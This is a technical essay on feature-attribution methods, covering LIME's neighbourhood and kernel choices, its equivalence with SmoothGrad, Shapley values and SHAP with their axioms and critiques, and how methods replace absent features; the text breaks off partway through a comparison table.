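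One example in the LIME paper is a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. LIME highlighted patches on the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. In 2016 this explanation took about ten minutes to compute, because the network had to process every altered copy of the photograph.

"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges that no linear surrogate will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. It suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input and showing the user the result.

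### The product function in two neighbourhoods

For the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1), let "absent" mean zero and decide by a coin flip whether each feature is present. The four equally likely copies are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all the copies have the same weight, least squares gives

g = 1/2 · x1 + 1/2 · x2 − 1/4

The coefficient of x1 is 1/2 because the average output is 1/2 when x1 is present and 0 when it is absent. At (1, 1) the surrogate predicts 3/4, although the model's output is 1. It is off by 1/4 at the other three points too, since no plane passes through all four. (Whether a false surrogate can explain anything is a question for a later section.)

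Now make small changes to the features instead of removing them. Write the altered input as (1 + u, 1 + v), where u and v are independent and average zero. The output is

(1 + u)(1 + v) = 1 + u + v + uv

The term uv has no linear relation to u or v, so it doesn't affect their least-squares coefficients, which are both 1. The surrogate is x1 + x2 − 1, which is the same as the gradient's linear approximation and is exact at (1, 1).

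So fitting a line near the same input can give either (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 1), depending on how the input is altered. "Local" in LIME's name refers to a distribution over altered inputs, which someone has to choose. On/off sampling suits questions about removing a feature, while small nudges suit questions about adjusting it.

The kernel width is part of this choice. In the on/off version, suppose that each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by a. Both coefficients are then 1/(1 + a). They equal 1/2 when a = 1 (no weighting) and 3/4 when a = 1/3, and they approach 1 as a approaches 0. By narrowing the kernel, a user can therefore move both coefficients anywhere between 1/2 and 1 without changing the model.

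### Tables and bins

LIME's standard program treats tables differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes its default settings and works out what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. The program divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make an altered input, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from that bin. It samples each feature separately, so correlations in the data disappear. A later section discusses the unrealistic inputs that result. The surrogate receives only a 1 for each feature in the same bin as the original and a 0 for every other feature.

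The weight depends on the number of features that changed bins:

π = exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is that number and ν is the kernel width

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features, so an altered input that differs in every feature has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which proposes a rival to LIME, gives the default as 0.75√d, and the same weighting formula would make the weight 0.41. Either way, the altered inputs cover the whole range of the training data and the farthest count about half as much as the nearest, so the default surrogate is hardly local.

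With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is the model's average output when that feature is in the original's bin minus its average output when the feature is in another bin. In the loan score 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments, suppose LIME's sampled incomes average 25, 40, 55 and 80 thousand in the four bins. Our applicant earns 40 thousand, which is in the second bin, and the other three bins average 53.3 thousand, so the coefficient of her income is 2 × (40 − 53.3) = −26.7. The comparison with the average applicant gave −20 instead, because that average includes her own bin and LIME's comparison leaves it out.

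Applicants whose features fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a bin's edge can get quite different explanations.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero. This fits an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME's lists recovered more than 90% of the features used by classifiers that relied on at most ten for any prediction. But they tested only which features LIME lists, and the sizes of the coefficients are less trustworthy.

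The product shows why. Under this sampling scheme, the coefficient of x1 is

(weighted average of x2 over the samples) × (average of x1 in its own bin − average of x1 in the other bins)

The value of x2 at the input affects the result only through its bin. Suppose that both features are roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as they often are after preprocessing. At (1, 1), LIME gives about 0.2 for each feature with the default kernel width, and 0 with a very wide kernel. The 0 is correct over the whole dataset, where raising x1 increases the output as often as it decreases it because x2 is negative half the time, but it doesn't describe the effect of x1 at (1, 1).

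### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

The choice of bins can remove a feature from the explanation. For example, suppose a linear model's data is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input is just above 0. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5. Values in that bin average 2.5 and values in the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the input's bin runs from −2 to 2. Values inside and outside it both average 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison with ten features, and changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

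Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found a similar effect of kernel width in an earlier version of their analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied a variant of LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from the input instead of counting bins. They tested it on the function 10x1 − 10x2, with eight other features that the function ignores. The two slopes are equal in size, but at a width of 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 was zero, but that of x1 was not.

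The kernel width can do this by shifting the centre of the weighted samples. A wide kernel centres them on the average of the data, and narrowing it moves the centre towards the input. At some widths, the centre can fall exactly in the middle of the input's bin for one feature. The samples above the bin then balance those below it, so the average output inside the bin equals the average outside, and the surrogate shows no effect for that feature.

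For linear models, the default weights avoid this problem because the kernel width cancels out of the coefficients. It does not cancel when features interact. In the product, suppose that x2 averages −4, −1, 0 and 1 in its four bins, and that the input's x1 and x2 are both in their top bins. A wide kernel gives x2 a weighted average of −1, which makes the coefficient of x1 negative. A narrow kernel moves that average towards 1, and the coefficient becomes positive. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on wine data and found that at least one coefficient changed sign as they varied LIME's kernel width.

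They advise using a large width, where the coefficients are stable, and consider the default satisfactory. But a large width achieves this stability by giving up locality. If a coefficient is positive for inputs like this one and negative over the whole dataset, a wide kernel will reliably give the negative number. A very narrow kernel doesn't work either. When almost all the weight is on samples in the same bins as the input, a constant fits them well, and the program's small penalty on large coefficients pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

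Garreau and von Luxburg fitted a decision tree to a function of two features that is flat except for a single bump. Because LIME counts bins, it gave a feature a large coefficient even far from the bump if the feature's value was in the same bin as the bump's. The paper adds that such matches are less common when there are many features.

### Differences between runs

LIME samples at random, so running it twice on the same prediction can give different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, lists this variation among the method's main problems, along with sensitivity to small changes in the input.

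The worse the surrogate fits, the more its coefficients vary between runs. If the model were linear in the present-or-absent parts, least squares without a penalty would recover the same coefficients from any sufficiently varied sample. In the coin-flip version of the product, the surrogate is off by 1/4 everywhere, and each coefficient has a standard deviation of roughly 1/(2√n) for n copies. With 100 copies this is 0.05, so about 95% of runs give x1 a coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6. With 5,000 copies, the default for tables, it is 0.007. Since the true coefficients are equal, LIME ranks the two features in random order at any sample size.

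Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples by proximity. Weighting can also make the noise worse, because it leaves fewer samples with much influence on the fit. For example, if a picture has 40 patches and each is removed with probability one half, a typical copy lacks 20. If the squared distance is the number of missing patches and σ = 2, that copy has a weight of exp(−5), or about 0.007. A copy that lacks only 10 has 12 times that weight, but only about one copy in a thousand is that close to the original. A few unusually close copies can therefore affect the fit disproportionately. Ribeiro and colleagues' own sampling method reduces this problem by first choosing at random how many parts to keep, which produces close copies more often.

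Mathematical guarantees are of little practical help. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a modified LIME, proves that a certain number of samples is enough for on/off LIME to come close to its limiting answer. That number includes a factor of 2^(4d), where d is the number of features, and for ten features this factor is about a trillion. Fewer samples may be enough, because the theorem doesn't show that so many are necessary. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 samples were enough for the average over 100 runs to match their formulas closely. They warn that convergence is much poorer at small kernel widths.

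Recent papers have tried to make LIME steadier and more accurate by changing the surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* compares its method, HF-LIME, with LIME and another variant on three kinds of classifier. It reports significantly lower prediction errors across all its datasets, and the errors also varied less. But a low or steady error doesn't guarantee steady coefficients. A more flexible surrogate is also expected to fit better, and lower errors don't show whether people can still read it.

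*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures stability by explaining the same input repeatedly and computing the cosine similarity between the lists of coefficients, where 1 means the same direction. A high score can hide changes that matter to a reader. For example, the lists (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the more important feature is different in each. Stability is also not evidence of accuracy. For example, LIME with five bins produces coefficients near zero for a central input on every run.

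### The equivalence with SmoothGrad

LIME never computes a slope, but a simplified version called C-LIME has the same expected output as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this result. C-LIME adds normally distributed noise to the features and fits an ordinary linear regression. It doesn't use bins or limit the number of features, and it doesn't weight the samples because the noise already keeps most of them close to the input.

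The proof is short when the noise has the same variance σ² in every feature and is independent between features. In a regression on independent features, the coefficient of feature i is its covariance with the output divided by its variance:

wi = cov(ai, f(a)) / σ², where a is the noisy input

A result called Stein's lemma says that for normally distributed noise

cov(ai, f(a)) = σ² · average of ∂f/∂ai

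Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which is SmoothGrad's attribution. For the product at (1, 1), both methods give (1, 1), as the calculation with small nudges did. For the previous section's saturated function at x = 2, with noise of standard deviation 1, C-LIME gives the same misleading 0.16 as SmoothGrad, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result.

Agarwal and colleagues use the equivalence to prove that both methods are robust to small changes in the input. If no gradient of the model is longer than M, moving the input by a distance r changes the expected explanation by at most M · r / (2σ). With M = 1 and σ = 0.5, two inputs 0.1 apart have expected explanations that differ by at most 0.1. More noise (a larger σ) gives a stronger guarantee but averages over a larger region.

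SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ in how many samples they need. Agarwal and colleagues prove upper bounds on this number, which grow with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad and slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster. C-LIME is therefore mainly useful when gradients are unavailable.

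The equivalence doesn't extend to LIME as people normally use it, with parts of the input either present or absent. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that if the model is smooth, LIME's coefficient for a patch is close to the sum of its pixels' attributions under a different gradient method, Integrated Gradients. On/off LIME and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also give the same result for the product, (1/2, 1/2). For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the coefficients in the limit of many samples and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees, but leaves more complex models to future work.

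### Eight methods as local linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju generalize these connections by describing eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, as linear fits to the model. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the distribution of altered inputs, and their loss, which is the measure of error that each fit minimizes.

LIME's loss compares the simple model's outputs with the original model's. Gradient methods can also be described as fitting a simple model near one input if the loss compares slopes instead. The slopes w with the smallest average squared distance from the original model's gradients over the neighbourhood are the average of those gradients. If the neighbourhood is made by adding normally distributed noise to the input, that average is SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. If the neighbourhood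 is the straight line from a baseline to the input, the average gives the slopes that Integrated Gradients multiplies by each feature's change from the baseline. SHAP can use the same present-or-absent copies as LIME but weights them differently, as the next section explains.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem: no method gives the best fit in every neighbourhood. We can check this for the two surrogates of the product. The table gives their average squared errors in both neighbourhoods, with nudges that have a standard deviation of 0.1:

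| Surrogate | Four on/off copies | Small nudges around (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 · x1 + 1/2 · x2 − 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.0676 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

Each surrogate is the best linear fit in the neighbourhood that produced it, but fits worse than the other surrogate in the other neighbourhood. One surrogate could be the best fit in both only if the model were itself linear, which would make a surrogate unnecessary.

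Sarpong and Commey cite this work to support their view that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. But once a question specifies the neighbourhood, anyone who can run the model can measure which surrogate better predicts the model's output there.

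## Shapley values and SHAP: dividing a prediction into shares

LIME's coefficients depend on a neighbourhood and a kernel width that someone has to choose. SHAP divides a prediction using Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a payoff. Shapley listed properties that a reasonable division should have and proved that only this rule has all of them. Much of SHAP's appeal comes from the impression that its numbers follow from principles rather than from settings.

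### Averaging over orders of arrival

The rule needs a value function v, where v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. For now, let every unknown feature take the baseline value 0. (The next section covers the alternatives.)

Imagine that the features arrive one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the prediction when it arrives. The credit depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. Many orders put the same features before feature i, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

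φi = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The features in S can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

Take f = x1 · x2 + 2 · x3 at (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline. There are six orders:

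| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Whichever of x1 and x2 is added later completes the product and is credited with its full value of 1, while x3 contributes 2 regardless of the order. The shares add up to the output, 3.

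The function (x1 + x2)/2 + 2 · x3 has the same shares, 1/2, 1/2 and 2, because x1 and x2 each add 1/2 in every order. But changing x1 to 0 lowers the first function from 3 to 2 and this one from 3 to 2.5. Someone who sees only the shares can't tell whether the model multiplies x1 and x2 or adds them.

### Why the axioms leave one answer

Shapley's result needs four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the prediction minus the prediction with no features known. This is completeness.
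- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

To show that only one division is possible, we first write the value function as a sum of pieces, one for each group of features. Each piece equals a fixed amount when the whole group is present and zero otherwise. For a single feature, that amount is what the feature adds to the baseline on its own. For a pair, it is the interaction between the two features, as defined in the first section. Larger groups work the same way, and every value function can be written as such a sum in exactly one way.

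The axioms determine how each piece is divided. Features outside the group add nothing, so they get zero. The group's members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to add up to the piece's amount. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares over all the pieces. Averaging over orders satisfies all four axioms, so it must produce the same totals.

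The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the features involved. The function x1 · x2 + 2 · x3 has only two non-zero pieces, 1 for the pair x1 and x2 and 2 for x3 alone, so x1 and x2 each get 1/2 and x3 gets 2.

### What SHAP added

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already applied Shapley values to single predictions. Lundberg and Lee connected them to LIME and other methods by treating an attribution as a surrogate model:

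g(z) = φ0 + φ1 · z1 + … + φn · zn

Each zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ0 is the prediction with no features known. They then imposed three conditions on the attributions. The first is completeness, and the second is that a feature missing from the explained input must get zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a feature adds at least as much to the prediction in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must be at least as large in the second.

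Lundberg and Lee conclude that only Shapley values satisfy these conditions. They rely on a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, but mistakenly drop his symmetry condition as redundant. The theorem holds if symmetry is restored. Without it, a method that always adds the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three conditions. Its credits add up to the right total, and missing features get nothing. Each feature's credit is one of the amounts it adds, so the credit can't fall if all those amounts rise or stay the same. Yet this method gives the product x1 · x2 the attribution (0, 1), while the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

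**KernelSHAP** computes the shares by fitting the surrogate to present-or-absent copies of the input, as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy with k of the n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of copies with k features present. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the surrogate to be exact at the baseline and at the input. For the product x1 · x2, this means that φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 1. The other two copies both have output 0, and least squares fits them best with φ1 = φ2 = 1/2. On the same four copies, LIME's surrogate was off by 1/4 everywhere. The SHAP surrogate is exact at two copies and off by 1/2 at the others.

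With ten features, SHAP gives a copy with one feature missing 70 times as much weight as a copy with five missing. It gives the same high weight to a copy with only one feature present, although that copy is almost as far from the input as possible. SHAP is therefore local only in the sense that it concerns one prediction, and its surrogate summarises the whole range between the baseline and the input.

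The exact regression needs all 2ⁿ copies, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30, plus a number of steps that grows as n³, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the copies. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. KernelSHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling orders of arrival needed.

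**TreeSHAP**, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. A tree sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds a number. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect whether the input reaches it, so all the others are dummies for that leaf. Additivity lets the algorithm compute shares for each tree and add them up. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, it takes about 400,000 steps, while trying every subset of 30 features would take about a billion.

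"Exact" here means exact for a given value function. The original TreeSHAP fills in unknown features using the proportion of training examples that reach each leaf (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP uses conditional absence, but the most common software uses marginal absence (*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, 2026). Two programs can therefore both compute "SHAP values" correctly and give different results.

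### Integrated Gradients as the continuous version

The Shapley value adds each feature in a single step. Robert Aumann and Shapley extended it to games in which each player is vanishingly small, and applying their version to a model gives Integrated Gradients.

For the function x1² · x2 at (1, 1), with zero as the baseline, each feature's Shapley value is 1/2. Whichever feature changes from 0 to 1 second gets the full credit of 1, and each comes second in half the orders. The shares change if each feature rises in two steps of 1/2 and the four steps are the players. There are six ways to interleave the two features' steps. Across these, x1's steps get total credits of 0, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, which average 7/12, or about 0.58. As the steps get smaller, this average approaches 2/3, the share that Integrated Gradients gives x1.

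When many small steps are taken in random order, all the features change at nearly the same rate. Halfway through the steps, about half of each feature's steps have been taken. The features therefore move along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and each step contributes its size multiplied by the slope at that point. Adding up one feature's contributions gives the integral in the Integrated Gradients formula.

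Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for copies of the input in which each feature is either present or absent, as *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes explicit. With two features, coded 1 for present and 0 for absent, these copies are the corners of a square. The functions x1 · x2 and x1² · x2 differ inside the square but agree at all four corners, so they get the same Shapley values. Integrated Gradients follows a path through the middle of the square, so it gives the two functions different shares.

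### The axioms as requirements on explanations

Shapley's axioms are about dividing something among players. An explanation doesn't have to divide anything, so applying each axiom to explanations needs a separate argument.

Efficiency makes sense for partners who share a profit, because every dollar has to go to somebody. An explanation can leave an interaction undivided. "x1 and x2 together added 1, and x3 added 2" is a complete account of x1 · x2 + 2 · x3, and it is more informative than the three shares. The equal split is necessary only because the method gives one number per feature and the numbers must add up.

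Lundberg and Lee tested whether people's explanations resemble SHAP's. In one task, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The profit was $1 for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The Shapley shares are $3, $2 and $0, because the two men who scored split the first $4 equally and the higher scorer gets the last dollar. People's answers matched SHAP much better than they matched LIME or DeepLIFT. However, the task was to share money, which is what the Shapley axioms were designed for.

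The other task, with 30 people, was closer to a prediction. A sickness score was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so SHAP, which averages over the two orders, gives each symptom 1. People's answers agreed with SHAP here too, which supports it as a way of assigning credit. But a doctor could easily take the two positive numbers to mean that curing the cough would lower the score, when a cure would raise the score from 2 to 5.

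If one feature fully determines another, a person might want to give all the credit to the cause, which symmetry can prevent. Frye, Feige and Rowat therefore proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends on how much the user knows about the causes.

Under the dummy axiom, the easiest to accept, a feature that adds nothing to any set gets a share of zero. But a feature with a share of zero may still matter a great deal. If the sickness score for a patient with both symptoms were 0 instead of 2, each symptom would add 5 in one order and subtract 5 in the other, and both shares would be zero. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns of this cancellation in SHAP values. The meaning of "adds nothing" also depends on the value function. *Null importance* (2026) compares value functions based on interventions,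 observed associations and predictive error, and argues that each implies a different notion of an unimportant feature.

Kumar and colleagues question additivity more than the other axioms. They cite a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others. Without additivity, other divisions can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom. One gives zero to the dummy features and splits the total equally among the rest. For x1 · x2 + 2 · x3, it gives each feature 1.

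But there is a good reason to reject the equal split. If the coefficient of x3 rises from 2 to 5, the split raises the attribution of x1 from 1 to 2, although the effect of x1 has not changed. Consistency rules this out, and together with efficiency and symmetry it leads to the Shapley value without an axiom about the sum of two games. I think this makes consistency a better foundation for SHAP than additivity, at least for someone who already wants a single number per feature.

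### Do the shares measure importance?

Kumar and colleagues accept the mathematics but deny that it measures the importance of features. One of their objections is that the shares depend on which features are counted as players. Suppose a prediction is worth 1 when features A and B are both known and 0 otherwise, so that each gets 1/2. If we add a feature C that is an exact copy of B, knowing either copy reveals the other. A then adds 1 unless it arrives first, which gives it 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The combined share of the two copies is now 1/3, down from 1/2 for B alone, although the predictions for real inputs are the same. If B is a sensitive attribute and C a stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures just because they included different features.

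Another objection is that the shares average over contrasts that people would consider separately. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at certain temperatures. When both mutations are present, people prefer to cite the temperature, because the long wings required it but would have grown with either mutation alone. The shares are the same as in the previous example, 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The Shapley value therefore ranks temperature first, which weakens the objection, but a reader can't tell from a share of 2/3 that the long wings would not have grown at other temperatures.

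Averaging can also give credit to a redundant feature. *MinShap* (2026) shows this for importance over a whole dataset, using a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and x3 influences the outcome. Once x3 is known, x1 adds nothing to the prediction. But x1 is useful when it is added first, so it still gets a credit of 1/3, where the total credit is 3.

Two further examples show that a feature's share does not measure how the output would change if the feature changed. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share, whatever its value. At x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1 the product is 1 and each share is 1/2, but raising x2 by 1 adds 10 to the output, while raising x1 by 1 adds only 0.1. The second example has a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output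 is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature's share is 2. That score is the maximum, so a person who took the positive share as a reason to raise x would lower their score.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the axioms define what the numbers mean and leave open how people should use them. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction from adding a feature, when the features are added in random order, and none of these examples shows that SHAP gets that average wrong.

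The reply works against the last two examples, which compare a contribution with a sensitivity. It works less well as a defence of how SHAP's inventors presented it. Lundberg and Lee propose SHAP values as a "unified measure of feature importance" and say that their theorem gives other additive methods a strong incentive to adopt them. That goes beyond fixing a meaning. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a related complaint by Verdinelli and Wasserman, that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. The average over orders is perfectly well defined, but few people have a question to which it is the answer. (A later section covers a theorem about which questions such attributions can answer.)

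### Features that are irrelevant in logic

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They show that a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a non-zero value.

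Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Setting x1 to 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. To compute the Shapley values, we now average the output over the two possible values of each unknown feature. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature known, 1 with x1 known, 5/4 with x2 known and 1 with both known.

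If x1 arrives first it adds 1/4, and if it arrives second it subtracts 1/4, so its share is 0. If x2 arrives first it adds 1/2, and if it arrives second it adds nothing, so its share is 1/4. x2 therefore gets all the credit, even though x1 being 1 guarantees the output whatever the value of x2.

The two rows where x1 is 0 cause this result. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write the outputs in those rows as 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of α. The table above uses α = 1/4. With α = 100, x2 scores 100, although the output is still 1 whenever x1 is 1.

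*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones by Shapley value in boolean functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same problem and say that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. But proofs that such functions exist don't show how often trained models behave this way. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the demand for practical examples by pointing to the vast number of counterexamples, though that number doesn't show how common they are in practice.

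The critics have also changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues blamed only the value function and proposed another one:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter matters if their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the small example, x1 is sufficient alone and x2 is not, so the repaired scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. This definition always gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero.

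The repair has a drawback, which the function x1 · x2 + 2 · x3 shows. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1. At (1, 1, 1), an output of exactly 3 is guaranteed only when all three features are held fixed, so each gets 1/3, and the scores don't show that x3 has a larger effect. For numerical outputs, the definition allows a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. With a tolerance of 1, fixing x3 alone is sufficient, because the output then can't fall below 2, and the scores become 0, 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose the tolerance, as with LIME's kernel width.

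Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between the top five features under each score on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ranked SHAP values by sign and size, the average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for the iris flower dataset. They call this essentially no correlation, which fits most of the larger datasets but not the small ones. To save time, their program tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set of features can pass because the sample happens to contain no counterexample.

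The obvious defence of SHAP is that relevance and contribution are different notions, so low overlap doesn't show which scores are wrong. In the small case, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and the score of 1/4 correctly averages that rise with the zero effect of x2 once x1 is known. This defence justifies the scores, but not the common habit of reading a zero as "this feature didn't matter", since a table with four rows is enough to provide a counterexample.

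### Interaction indices

Many of these problems arise because one number per feature can't show how features work together. Lundberg and Lee named the estimation of interactions as a next step, and game theory already had tools for it. With a set S of other features already present, the first section's measure of the interaction between features i and j becomes

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

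The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the sets S, weighted as if i and j arrived as a single player. For x1 · x2 + 2 · x3, the index is 1 for the pair x1 and x2 and 0 for the other pairs. For (x1 + x2)/2 + 2 · x3, it is 0 for every pair. The index therefore distinguishes the two functions, which had identical shares.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee use this index for tree models. They subtract half of each pair's interaction from the share of each feature in the pair, and call what remains of a feature's share its main effect. The product model then has main effects of 0, 0 and 2 and an interaction of 1, while the additive model has main effects of 1/2, 1/2 and 2 and no interaction.

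The difficulty returns when three features interact. For x1 · x2 · x3 at (1, 1, 1), each pair has an interaction of 0 when the third feature is absent and 1 when it is present, so each pair's index is the average, 1/2. Each feature's share is 1/3, and subtracting half of each of its two interactions leaves a main effect of −1/6. The total is still 1, but the main effects are negative even though raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, instead gives each single feature 0 and each pair 1/3. The results differ because the two indices use different conventions to spread a three-way interaction over pairs.

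Reporting the amount for every group of features would avoid this, since those amounts completely determine the value function. But 20 features form over a million groups, and the 190 pairs alone are a lot to read for one prediction.

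## What it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley values require predictions from incomplete inputs, which most models can't make. The loan score 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments can't be calculated without both numbers, and an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. Every method that removes features therefore has to substitute other values, and the attribution depends on which values it uses.

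### Replacements

The simplest replacement is a **fixed value**, such as zero or the average, which serves the same purpose as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, favour it because the user can choose it to suit the question. For example, a refused loan applicant can't change her age, so the user can give the baseline the same age. Age then gets a share of zero, and the whole difference between the model's outputs for her and for the baseline is divided among features she can change.

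**Occlusion** applies the same idea to pictures. It covers one patch, often with a grey square, and records how far the class score falls. But the square adds edges to the picture, and the score may fall because of them. **Blurring** the patch avoids hard edges but removes only fine detail. A blurred patch of sky is still blue, so if the network relies on the colour, the score hardly changes and the sky looks unimportant.

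Other methods draw many replacements from data and average the model's outputs. Suppose we know that an applicant earns 40 thousand, and we want to remove her missed payments. **Marginal absence** draws the number of missed payments from all applicants. **Conditional absence** draws it only from applicants who earn about 40 thousand. In symbols, with xS for the known features and Z for the replacements:

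marginal: v(S) = average of f(xS, Z), with Z drawn from the whole dataset

conditional: v(S) = average of f(xS, Z), with Z drawn from records that match xS

Marginal absence takes all the replacement values in an altered copy from the same record, so it keeps the correlations among them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also lists a "product of marginals", which draws each replacement value separately, and a version that draws uniformly from a feature's range.

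The shares for the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1) show how much this matters. Suppose both features are 0 in half the data and both are 1 in the other half, as in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi.

| Replacement | Neither known | One known | Both known | Share of each feature |
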